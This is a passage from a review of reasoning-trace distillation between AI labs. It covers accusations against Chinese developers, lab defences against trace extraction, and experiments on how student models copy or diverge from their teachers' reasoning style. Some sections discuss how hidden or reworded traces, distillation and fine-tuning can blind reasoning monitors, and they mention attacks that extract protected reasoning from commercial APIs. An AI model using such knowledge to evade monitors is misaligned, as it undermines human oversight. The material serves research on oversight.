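| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude, GPT | Qwen family |

The agencies also accuse Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and StepFun, which they say used Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4. Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone, according to CNAS (2026), another American think tank.

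Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched the company's public product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has not published the data behind it. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, which also cover different periods.

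Counting exchanges is a poor way to judge whether models reason alike. Most of the activity that Anthropic describes was aimed at coding, tool use and similar skills, and those exchanges may contain a finished program but no reasoning trace. MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three in February, but Anthropic doesn't mention traces in its account of it. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest, did involve collecting reasoning text. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would give a student model a reward signal but no wording to imitate. Moonshot, according to Anthropic, tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase. How many traces any of these companies obtained or used is unknown. The number would not have to be large, since in s1 a model learned to reason at length from a thousand traces.

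The advisory makes allegations about specific models, for example that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2. It also alleges that MiniMax took chain-of-thought reasoning, among other things, for M2. Its list for DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025 and names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, more than half a year after R1. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but not to the R1 whose traces so many other models learned from. Of the twelve teachers listed, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1's release, and neither is a reasoning model. The advisory is therefore weak evidence that R1 got its style of reasoning from an American model.

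Another accusation concerns reasoning text specifically. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blames people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and is unsure whether the rest is connected. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons. OpenAI doesn't say that any model was trained on what the users obtained.

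### Replies from China and the companies

DeepSeek gave its own account of R1's origins a year before the advisory, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. In the accompanying material, the company said it had pretrained the underlying model, V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This denial covers only R1 and OpenAI's models, so it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about Claude.

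Moonshot's position on OpenAI's accusation is less clear. Johnson had asked the company for comment by the time his article appeared. Alibaba has issued a denial, but SCSP notes that it concerned a separate allegation about the supply of graphics processors, so it doesn't answer Anthropic.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. That warning is about trade policy and is not evidence of which models trained on which reasoning traces.

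Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues in its February post that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. The accused companies have commercial and legal reasons to present their progress as their own. A court case or an outside audit with access to training data could settle the matter. Without one, it is fair to say only that several American companies and agencies have accused the same few Chinese developers, some with fairly detailed evidence, and that the share of any model's reasoning that came from distillation is unknown.

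### Laboratories hide their traces

Leading labs have been making their models' reasoning harder to copy. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of full reasoning traces since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Google still displayed Gemini's traces when the s1 team collected them, but switched to summaries a few months later.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) cites early evidence that these defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true fall may be smaller.

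OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's testers may not have tried everything that a determined outsider would.

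Both companies also measured how much a student model gains from full traces. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a student that Anthropic trained on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI found that exact traces gave an advantage in coding and defensive security. These results explain why a distiller would want the whole text, but the experiments measured skill, and a student could become more skilled without coming to sound like the model that produced the traces.

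If distillers only have summaries of a teacher's reasoning, their students may pick up the summariser's style instead of the teacher's. Several students of one provider could then still resemble each other, but in a style that the teacher doesn't use when it reasons. The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses when they suspect distillation, to make the data less valuable. A student trained on those responses would learn something other than its teacher's normal output.

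The defences may not end the copying either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student undergoes further reinforcement learning. Martindale points out that distillers can also buy records of conversations from third parties, which is hard to block. Anthropic warns that they can move to models with weaker protection. Open-weight models have the weakest, since anyone can run them and read the complete trace. As closed laboratories shut off access, more developers may train on traces from the same few open models, which would concentrate model ancestry further.

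Hiding traces also weakens oversight. O'Shei argues that users need the reasoning text because it is often the first sign that an autonomous process has gone wrong. The developer can still run a monitor on the full trace, but its customers can't, and neither can independent researchers who want to test one monitor on several companies' models. Most public evidence on reasoning similarity and monitor transfer will therefore come from open-weight models, whose traces are available and whose ancestry is sometimes known.

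### From exposure to resemblance

A training record can establish that a student model was exposed to a teacher's text, but how much the student resembles the teacher afterwards depends on what it copied and how much later training changed it. SWE-1.7 certainly descends from Kimi, but it has been through a long further round of reinforcement learning. It scores 42.3 percent on a coding benchmark where Kimi K2.7 Code scores 30.1 percent, so its behaviour has clearly changed, and its reasoning traces may have changed too. Inferring exposure from resemblance is no safer, because shared training recipes and web text can also make models alike. SCSP similarly says that convergence between Chinese and American benchmark scores does not establish its cause.

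If the records omit some cases of distillation, comparisons of blind spots between related and unrelated pairs of models would also understate its effect. Suppose that monitors miss the same case 6 percent of the time for related pairs and 3 percent for unrelated ones. If half of the pairs that the researcher believes to be unrelated actually had a common teacher, that group's average rises to 4.5 percent, and the measured difference falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5.

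Indirect exposure is even harder to rule out. Any model pretrained on web pages from 2025 or later was probably trained on some of R1's traces, or on text by other models that learned from them. For a clean comparison group, researchers may have to use older base models or train their own student models with a known teacher.

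## Distillation experiments on what a student copies

Researchers who train a student model themselves know which traces it learned from and can compare it with the same model before training. In these experiments, students easily pick up the style of a teacher's reasoning. The evidence that they also copy its structure is weaker, and some common practices make a student's reasoning less like its teacher's.

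### Traces that imitate a style

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested how much of a student's improvement comes from style. They first analysed 17,000 successful traces from a leading reasoning model. The model typically framed the problem, explored approaches, verified results and combined the findings. Phrases they call pivots marked the moves between these stages. "Wait" flags an error, "Let me check" begins a verification, "What if" opens an alternative, and "Now I see how" connects earlier ideas. About 96 percent of the traces contained at least three of the four kinds.

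Lippmann and Yang then wrote this pattern into a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. They described the stages, gave examples of the pivots and asked for as much backtracking as possible. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each question, and they kept only traces with the right answer. This produced about 18,000 imitation traces, which they compared with an equal number of real traces from R1.

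Two more datasets served as controls. One contained imitation traces altered to lead to wrong answers, and the other contained R1's answers without any traces. The table gives the percentage of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 that each student solved.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Real R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
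| Imitation traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Imitation traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

Training on imitation traces gave the two smaller students 87 and 95 percent of the gain from real traces, and the largest student 54 percent. After training on GPT-4o's imitations, the largest student solved 46.7 percent of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. GPT-4o itself solved only 16.7 percent with the same prompt, so the student did more than copy its teacher's skill. The traces probably taught it to write at length and check its work, which let it use knowledge it already had. Students trained on either kind of trace wrote much longer responses than their starting models.

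Even the traces with wrong answers raised scores by 3 to 12 points. But these traces still contained correct reasoning up to the answer, and Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style is enough by itself. Their comparison also lacks a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions, so it doesn't show how much the pivots add to a plain worked solution.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" influences a student more than most other words do, even though it carries little information about the problem. Imitation training has the largest effect on tokens to which the student gives a low probability. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 10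 percent gets nine times the increase of one with a probability of 90 percent. Ding and colleagues found that the probabilities of "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed below average throughout training.

A student model can learn to write "Wait" and "Let me check" from a teacher that used those phrases because it was prompted to. A monitor that treats the phrases as proof that a model checked its work could be wrong about both the student and the teacher.

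### Tracing each sentence to its source

Benchmark scores don't reveal whose habits a student follows when it writes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a method for tracing the likely origin of each sentence:

1. The distilled student answers test questions, and a program splits its responses into sentences.
2. The researchers feed each response to the teacher, the original student (the model before distillation) and the distilled student. They record the probability that each model assigns to every token, given the text before it.
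3. For each model, they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a sentence. If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. This keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens.
4. They compare the three means and put the sentence in one of four classes.

The rules use two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and apply in the order shown. The invented examples use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.15$.

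| Class | Rule | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three means lie within α of each other | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Teacher | The teacher's mean exceeds the original student's by more than β | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Student | The original student's mean exceeds the teacher's by more than β | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Boosted | The teacher and original student are close, but the distilled student differs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

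A Boosted sentence is one that both models could already have written and that distillation made more likely. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ by asking ten annotators which differences looked negligible. For each model and test, they chose the $\beta$ that best separated the classes.

They applied the method to two R1 students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 800 traces from several teachers. Averaged over positions in the responses, Teacher and Boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the text, and Shared and Student sentences made up the rest. The split between Teacher and Boosted is less certain because it depends on the threshold $\beta$. For the 7B student on AIME, Teacher sentences clearly dominated most responses at $\beta = 0.15$, but the two classes overlapped heavily at $\beta = 0.2$.

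Teacher sentences persisted on new questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They were especially common at the start of responses, where the students analysed the question and planned their next steps. In both R1 students, they were also more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. But both tests are standard reasoning benchmarks, so we can't tell from these results whether a teacher's habits persist on very different work, such as running a company's computer systems.

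Some of what looks like copying was a habit of the original model that distillation strengthened. Sentences that questioned earlier work or changed direction appeared among the Student sentences and were more frequent among the Boosted ones. A shared starting model could therefore make students more alike.

The method is less reliable on long responses. Past about 4,000 tokens, it labeled nearly all of the 7B student's sentences as Teacher sentences. The student's starting model handles only about 4,000 tokens of context, so it probably assigned a low probability to any later sentence, whether or not the student had learned it from the teacher.

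Teacher sentences might also just be sentences any reasoning model would write. To test this, Liu and colleagues analyzed a student trained on R1's traces as if its teacher were gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Teacher sentences then became the rarest class, so the label does reflect something specific to R1. Using a teacher more similar to R1 would be a harder test. The method also needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to text it didn't write. Outsiders can get these from open-weight models but generally not from closed ones, so the method can't settle the accusations that Chinese models learned from Claude or GPT.

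Developers may have a reason to make students more like their teachers. When Liu and colleagues chose the training traces with the most Teacher sentences, average mathematics scores were 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with random selection. In the one setting where they checked, the student also wrote more Teacher sentences afterwards.

### Structure on easy and hard problems

A student that copies its teacher's phrases may still put its steps in a different order. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compares R1 with three of its students on 748 mathematics problems at three levels. It includes QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, as a control from outside the R1 family.

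One language model drew up a list of step types from R1's traces, such as "Calculation" and "Conclusion". Another then labelled every paragraph of every trace. On a sample of 150 steps, its labels agreed closely with those of one of the researchers. Matos and colleagues counted how often each type of step led to each other type, and compared the resulting probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

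$$D(p_i \,\|\, q_i) = \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that R1 moves from step type $i$ to step type $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the same probability for the other model. Suppose R1 follows a calculation with a check half the time and a conclusion the other half, while a student checks only 10 percent of the time and otherwise concludes. The divergence for that type of step is about 0.51. It would be zero if the two models behaved identically.

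| Level of problem | Divergence of R1's students from R1 | Divergence of QwQ-32B from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.36 to 1.83 | 0.27 |
| High school | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.07 |
| College | 0.29 to 0.78 | 0.26 |

On high-school problems, R1's students and QwQ both followed R1's pattern closely. On elementary problems, QwQ stayed close but the students diverged sharply. A separate measure, cosine similarity, gave the same result, at 0.80 to 0.83 for the students and 0.96 for QwQ. The students also devoted about 20 percent less text than R1 to verification on the elementary problems.

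Matos and colleagues think the training method explains the difference. R1's students only imitated traces, whereas QwQ, like R1, received rewards for correct answers, which can teach a model to check its work. If they are right, a shared training method can make models more alike in structure than shared traces do. The evidence comes from one control model and covers only mathematics. The researchers also ran two of the students in compressed form, which can degrade a model. Compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because they compressed QwQ too, and the 70B student, which they accessed through a commercial service, also diverged.

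The result complicates monitor transfer. A student's traces might resemble the R1 traces a monitor was tuned on when tasks are moderately hard, but less so when they are easy, and an AI agent's work includes plenty of easy steps.

### Changes inside the student

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked at what distillation changes inside a model. They compared R1's Qwen students at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with their starting models. Their tool was a crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of two models with a single list of features. A feature is a direction in that activity, often one that becomes active in a recognisable kind of text. For each feature, Baek and Tegmark computed

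$$r = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{student}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{start}} \rVert + \lVert w_{\text{student}} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the size of the feature's contribution in each model. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it is almost unique to the student.

Most of the 32,768 features were close to 0.5, so distillation had left much of the model's internal organisation in place. Some of the features most specific to the students became active when the model corrected itself, often at the word "Wait", and others when it checked a calculation. On average, features were most specific to the student in the 14B model.

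Baek and Tegmark then switched off the features that fired on words like "Wait" and "Therefore". This made such words much less likely in the student but had little effect on the starting model. Strengthening a self-reflection feature had the opposite effect. Asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3, the unmodified student wrote 289 words and answered 6, while the student with the strengthened feature wrote 970 words and answered 4.

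These interventions show that distillation created internal features that produce the new phrases. But the comparison was with the starting model, so it can't show whether R1 has similar features. It is also unclear how often the feature behind "Wait" makes the model re-examine the problem rather than just produce the word.

### Full traces, summaries and answers

Leading laboratories now hide their models' full reasoning traces, so a distiller may have only summaries or final answers to train on. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could learn from such material. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model scored 0.8 percent without fine-tuning and 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone. Training on reasoning text from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini raised the score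 to between 52 and 55 percent.

The paper calls this reasoning text "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another. The students probably saw only summaries. They still did nearly as well as a student of the same type that learned from the full traces of a 7B R1 student and scored about 57 percent. Summaries seem to be enough to teach simple word problems, but full traces may matter more for harder work, as they did in Anthropic's test on real software tasks.

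The gains were smaller on MATH, a harder test. Training on answers alone raised the student's score from 1 to 11 percent, and training on reasoning text raised it to between 12 and 16 percent. Starting scores this low probably mean the untrained model often failed to give an answer in the required format, so some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

Allouah and colleagues didn't measure how the students wrote, so their results don't show whether students pick up a summariser's style.

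### Practices that pull students away from their teachers

A distiller can keep a teacher's answers and replace its reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a Qwen model to reconstruct the reasoning trace Qwen3.8-Max had produced, given the conversation and the final answer. A second model learned to spot the reconstructions, and Wang trained the two against each other for five rounds. By the end, an independent AI judge gave the reconstructions an average authenticity score of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real Qwen traces.

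Wang then trained a 9B Qwen student on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Claude Fable 5. Trained on Fable's own traces, the student solved 64.6 percent of HumanEval+ and 52.4 percent of MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. Trained on Qwen-style traces for the same answers, it solved 68.3 and 59.5 percent. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn.

That explanation is doubtful. Wang trained only one student on each dataset, and the scores were unstable. The student trained on Fable's traces fell from 66 to 34 percent on HumanEval+ partway through training and then recovered, a swing much larger than the final gap of 3.7 points. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. But another student, trained on Qwen3.8-Max's real traces and answers, which are certainly in the family style, scored only 47.0 and 24.6 percent. Wang acknowledges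 that the comparisons don't isolate style from other differences.

If more laboratories trained models on reasoning traces generated backwards from a teacher's answers, models that learned from Claude's answers might reason in the style of Qwen. Models from different laboratories would reason less alike if each laboratory used its own model family's style, but more alike if many bought traces from the same generator. Wang already offers generated traces through a data service, which so far supplies only Qwen's style. Because the generator starts from the answer, these traces can't record how the teacher reached it.

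Providers could also reword traces before showing them to users. Ding and colleagues propose using a small model to remove self-talk and put each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. Self-talk words fell from 2.9 percent of the text to 0.4 percent, and most readers in a small survey found the result about as informative as the original. Students learned less from the reworded traces, with average scores on four benchmarks falling from 69.8 to 63.7 percent for a 32B student and from 60.8 to 49.8 percent for a 14B one. The benchmark comparison tested both changes together, so it doesn't show which lowered scores more.

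A student model trained on reworded traces would probably write "Wait" less often than its teacher. But if several providers reworded traces in the same way, their students could converge on the new style instead. The reworded traces would also lose the order of the teacher's reasoning, which matters to anyone trying to see when a model made a decision.

More aggressive defences change the teacher's text as the model generates it. Allouah and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher away from tokens that would help a student learn. It cut an ordinary student's GSM8K score from 57 to 34 percent. They then had the student favour the most useful traces, with weights proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ estimates how much training on a trace would improve the student's answers to other problems and $\eta$ controls how selective the student is. This student reached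 52 percent. Some of the defended traces had degenerated into repeating the word "raid", and the weighting reduces the influence of such traces. A distiller who weights traces this way can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, and may also pick up more of the teacher's normal style.

Later fine-tuning can remove reasoning traces altogether. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* describes fine-tuning four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate traces. A trace counted as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions while their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 percent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

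An 8B Llama student of R1 lost all its valid traces on chemistry questions when its training examples had no reasoning block, but kept 71 percent when they contained an empty one. The loss of valid traces also spread to other subjects. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60 percent of GSM8K problems. It got 98 percent of those problems right, compared with 80 percent of all GSM8K problems.

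Excluding the empty block from the training loss preserved many more traces in most models. Adding traces from GPT-5-mini worked even better for the Llama student, which then wrote valid traces almost every time. But the same approach left Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, with valid traces on only 22 percent of GSM8K problems. Students of the same teacher may therefore not even share a format. A company that customises an open model could leave its monitor with no reasoning traces to read, even if the original model's style was familiar.

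### From small students to frontier models

Most of the students in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The training loss works the same way in larger models, so a frontier model that imitated another model's traces would probably pick up some of their wording too, though how much is hard to predict. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, imitation traces gave the largest student a smaller share of the possible gain on MATH500, but a larger share than the smallest student on AIME. Liu and colleagues found that Boosted sentences were more common in the wrong answers of their two smaller students, but in the later parts of LIMO-v2's responses they were more common in correct answers. These models also differ in their starting points and training data, so size may not explain the differences.

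A frontier developer may also combine traces from several teachers and its own earlier models, then apply far more reinforcement learning than any of these students received. This training could erase a borrowed style, or strengthen it if it helps the model earn rewards.

Mathematics problems are easy to score, but they limit how much reasoning can vary. Most sound solutions to an equation involve a calculation and perhaps a check, so even unrelated models may structure their reasoning alike. Similarity could be much lower on open-ended tasks. Mathematics problems also give a model little reason to conceal anything. Researchers can use them to test whether a student copies a teacher's phrases, such as "Wait", but testing whether it also copies a habit of leaving shortcuts out of the written reasoning requires tasks where the teacher has something to omit.

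A cleaner test of style would be to train some copies of one starting model on R1's traces and others on QwQ's traces for the same questions. Both teachers have open weights, so researchers could attribute every sentence to one or the other. Repeating the measurement after long reinforcement learning of the kind frontier models receive would show how much of each teacher's style remains.

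## Comparisons of the reasoning of released models

Few released models have a training history as clear as that of a student model trained in an experiment, but researchers can still compare their traces on the same problems. Classifiers can usually identify which model produced a trace, even though models from different laboratories go through much the same steps in much the same proportions.

### Traits that identify a model

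Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, developed a method called LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy) that finds differences between two models and describes them in words. It works as follows:

1. An annotating model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads one trace from each model on the same question and proposes traits that distinguish them, such as circular reasoning. Code names hide which models wrote the traces.
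2. The annotator looks for these traits in traces on other questions. In one version it records only whether a trait is present, and in another it counts how often the trait occurs.
3. A classifier learns from these records to predict which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the annotator reads that pair and proposes more traits. The process stops after 20 consecutive rounds without a new trait, or at a fixed limit on training examples.

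The classifier uses logistic regression. If the two models are A and B, the probability that A wrote a trace is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_c w_c x_c)}}$$

where $x_c$ records trait $c$, $w_c$ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $b$ is zero, "rechecks the answer's format" has a weight of 2, and "reasons in circles" has a weight of −1.5. A trace with only the first trait comes from A with a probability of 88 percent. If it has both traits, the probability falls to 62 percent.

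Chen and colleagues tested LOT on 24,444 traces from 12 open models, covering mathematics, science and code. When the models differed substantially in size, base family or speciality, LOT identified the source correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the traits reflect how a model was trained. Seed-Coder, which learned to reason only on programming tasks, wrote a Python function for 20 percent of the mathematics problems. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format, probably because a model gets no reward in training if the scoring program can't find its answer.

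Traces are harder to tell apart when models share a teacher or a base model, but it is often still possible. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from Qwen3-32B, so Chen and colleagues could compare students with their teacher. LOT distinguished the smallest student, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, from the teacher 80 to 93 percent of the time. Accuracy fell as the student's size approached the teacher's. In a separate comparison of six larger models, LOT was less accurate on pairs with a common base, such as QwQ-32B and the 14B Qwen model distilled from R1.

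On the hardest questions, knowing which traits were present was often not enough to tell two models apart, even when they had different base models, but counting how often each trait appeared helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models use similar strategies on these questions but at different rates.

A classifier can tell two models apart with high accuracy even if they reason in similar ways. LOT stops adding traits once it has enough to separate the models, and a single consistent difference can be enough. If two models wrote identical traces except that one always began with "Okay" and the other with "Right", a classifier could identify the model every time from the first word.

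### A common set of steps

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) looked for common features in 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models in six families. They picked out three-word phrases that often begin a sentence, such as "let me check", and grouped them by meaning into seven reasoning moves, including backtracking ("wait, no"), hypothesising and drawing a conclusion. Every model used all seven, but this is a weak form of similarity because the categories are so broad that most long reasoning in English would contain them.

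The same study shows how much of a model's identity survives in its choice of moves and phrases. A classifier that used both named the right model out of 12 for 79.9 percent of traces, compared with 8.3 percent by chance. Its mistakes often involved related models:

| Pair | Relationship | How often the classifier mistook one for the other |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 70B Llama student and 32B Qwen student | Same teacher, different bases | 41% and 29% |
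| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same developer | 21 to 26% |
| Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2 | Same developer | 10% and 5% |

The classifier confused the two R1 students with each other more often than any other pair. It confused R1's 32B student with QwQ-32B less often, even though both come from the same Qwen base. This is the most direct evidence from released models that a common teacher can make styles more alike than a common base does. But it comes from only a few models, and R1's students also share their training examples and their developer's methods. The Claude result is harder to interpret because the text may have been summaries.

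The mix of steps varies much less from model to model. For *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 sorted 410,991 sentences by 15 models into eight categories adapted from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of text in four of these categories.

| Model | Analysing the problem | Carrying out steps | Exploring | Verifying |
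|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| R1's 32B Qwen student | 25.2 | 36.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.8 | 37.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o, which has no separate trace | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini, visible answer only | 31.9 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

Distilled models largely preserve their teacher's profile, as Li and colleagues conclude, but models that weren't distilled from R1 can also have profiles close to R1's. Across all eight categories, about 7 percent of R1's text would have to change category to match the profile of its 32B student, compared with about 5 percent to match that of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. A similar mix of steps is therefore weak evidence that one model learned from another.

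Models also link their reasoning steps in similar ways. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step in 1,260 traces relates to earlier ones, for example when a calculation prompts a plan to verify it. The paper compares models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the one Matos and colleagues used. It is zero when two models use the different types of link in the same proportions.

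The divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, was 0.083. The divergence between QwQ-32B and R1, the reasoning models built on them, was 0.010. For scale, suppose that models follow each calculation with either a check or a conclusion. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.083 would separate a model that checks half the time from one that checks 13 percent of the time, and a divergence of 0.010 would separate it from one that checks 36 percent of the time.

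Reasoning training seems to have made these two companies' models much more similar in how they structure their reasoning. This similarity could have arisen without a common teacher, since the training data may not have overlapped. The task affected the structure more than the model did, since the maps for mathematics, science and argument formed separate groups whichever model wrote the traces.

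### Style in newer models

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) includes a style analysis of newer models. Six open-weight models (Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling) each solved the same 78 programming contest problems and 12 AIME problems four times. The paper compares their traces with reference traces that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2.5 produced for the same problems.

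For each pair of sources, the researchers trained a classifier on the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences, such as "wait" or "hmm". They scaled the counts so that the classifier couldn't use the length of a trace, and tested it on problems not seen in training so that it couldn't rely on a problem's subject matter.

They report the result as an area under the curve (AUC). The classifier scores each trace on how much it resembles source A, and the AUC is the probability that a random trace from A scores higher than a random trace from B. If A's traces score 0.9 and 0.6 and B's score 0.7 and 0.2, A's trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every pair correctly.

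Kimi-K2.5's new traces scored 0.52 against its own reference traces, which is about chance, as expected for traces from the same model. All other comparisons with the reference traces scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The open models' styles were therefore still easy to distinguish from those of the two closed models, although several developers of the open models have been accused of distilling closed models.

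Related models can still get a high score. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.94 against its immediate predecessor, Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K3 scored 1.00 against Kimi-K2.5, and GLM-5.2, from another company, scored 0.95. By this measure, GLM-5.2's style is nearly as close to Kimi-K2.5's as Kimi-K2.6's is. Successive models from one lab can differ as clearly as models from competing labs, at least in the small details of wording that this classifier uses.

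### The effect of a four-word opening

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a few words could reveal an otherwise hidden resemblance. They started one model's reasoning with the first four words of another model's trace, let the first model write the rest, and removed those four words before comparing styles. A lower AUC means that the model's style moved towards the reference.

| Model | Source of the opening | AUC against that source without the opening | With the opening |
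|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.2 | Kimi-K2.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, Inkling, Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 0.98 or above and did not move noticeably towards either closed model, even with openings of up to 16 words. When a model continued from four words of its own earlier reasoning, its style hardly changed, so merely supplying an opening doesn't explain the shifts.

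The researchers then listed the 40 words and short phrases most characteristic of each set of traces. GLM-5.2 and Opus shared none of them at first, but shared 15 after GLM-5.2 received an Opus opening, including variations on "hmm let me reconsider". Kimi-K3 shared 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol without any opening, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 wrote much less after an Opus opening. Kimi-K3's median trace fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500, closer to Opus's 1,100.

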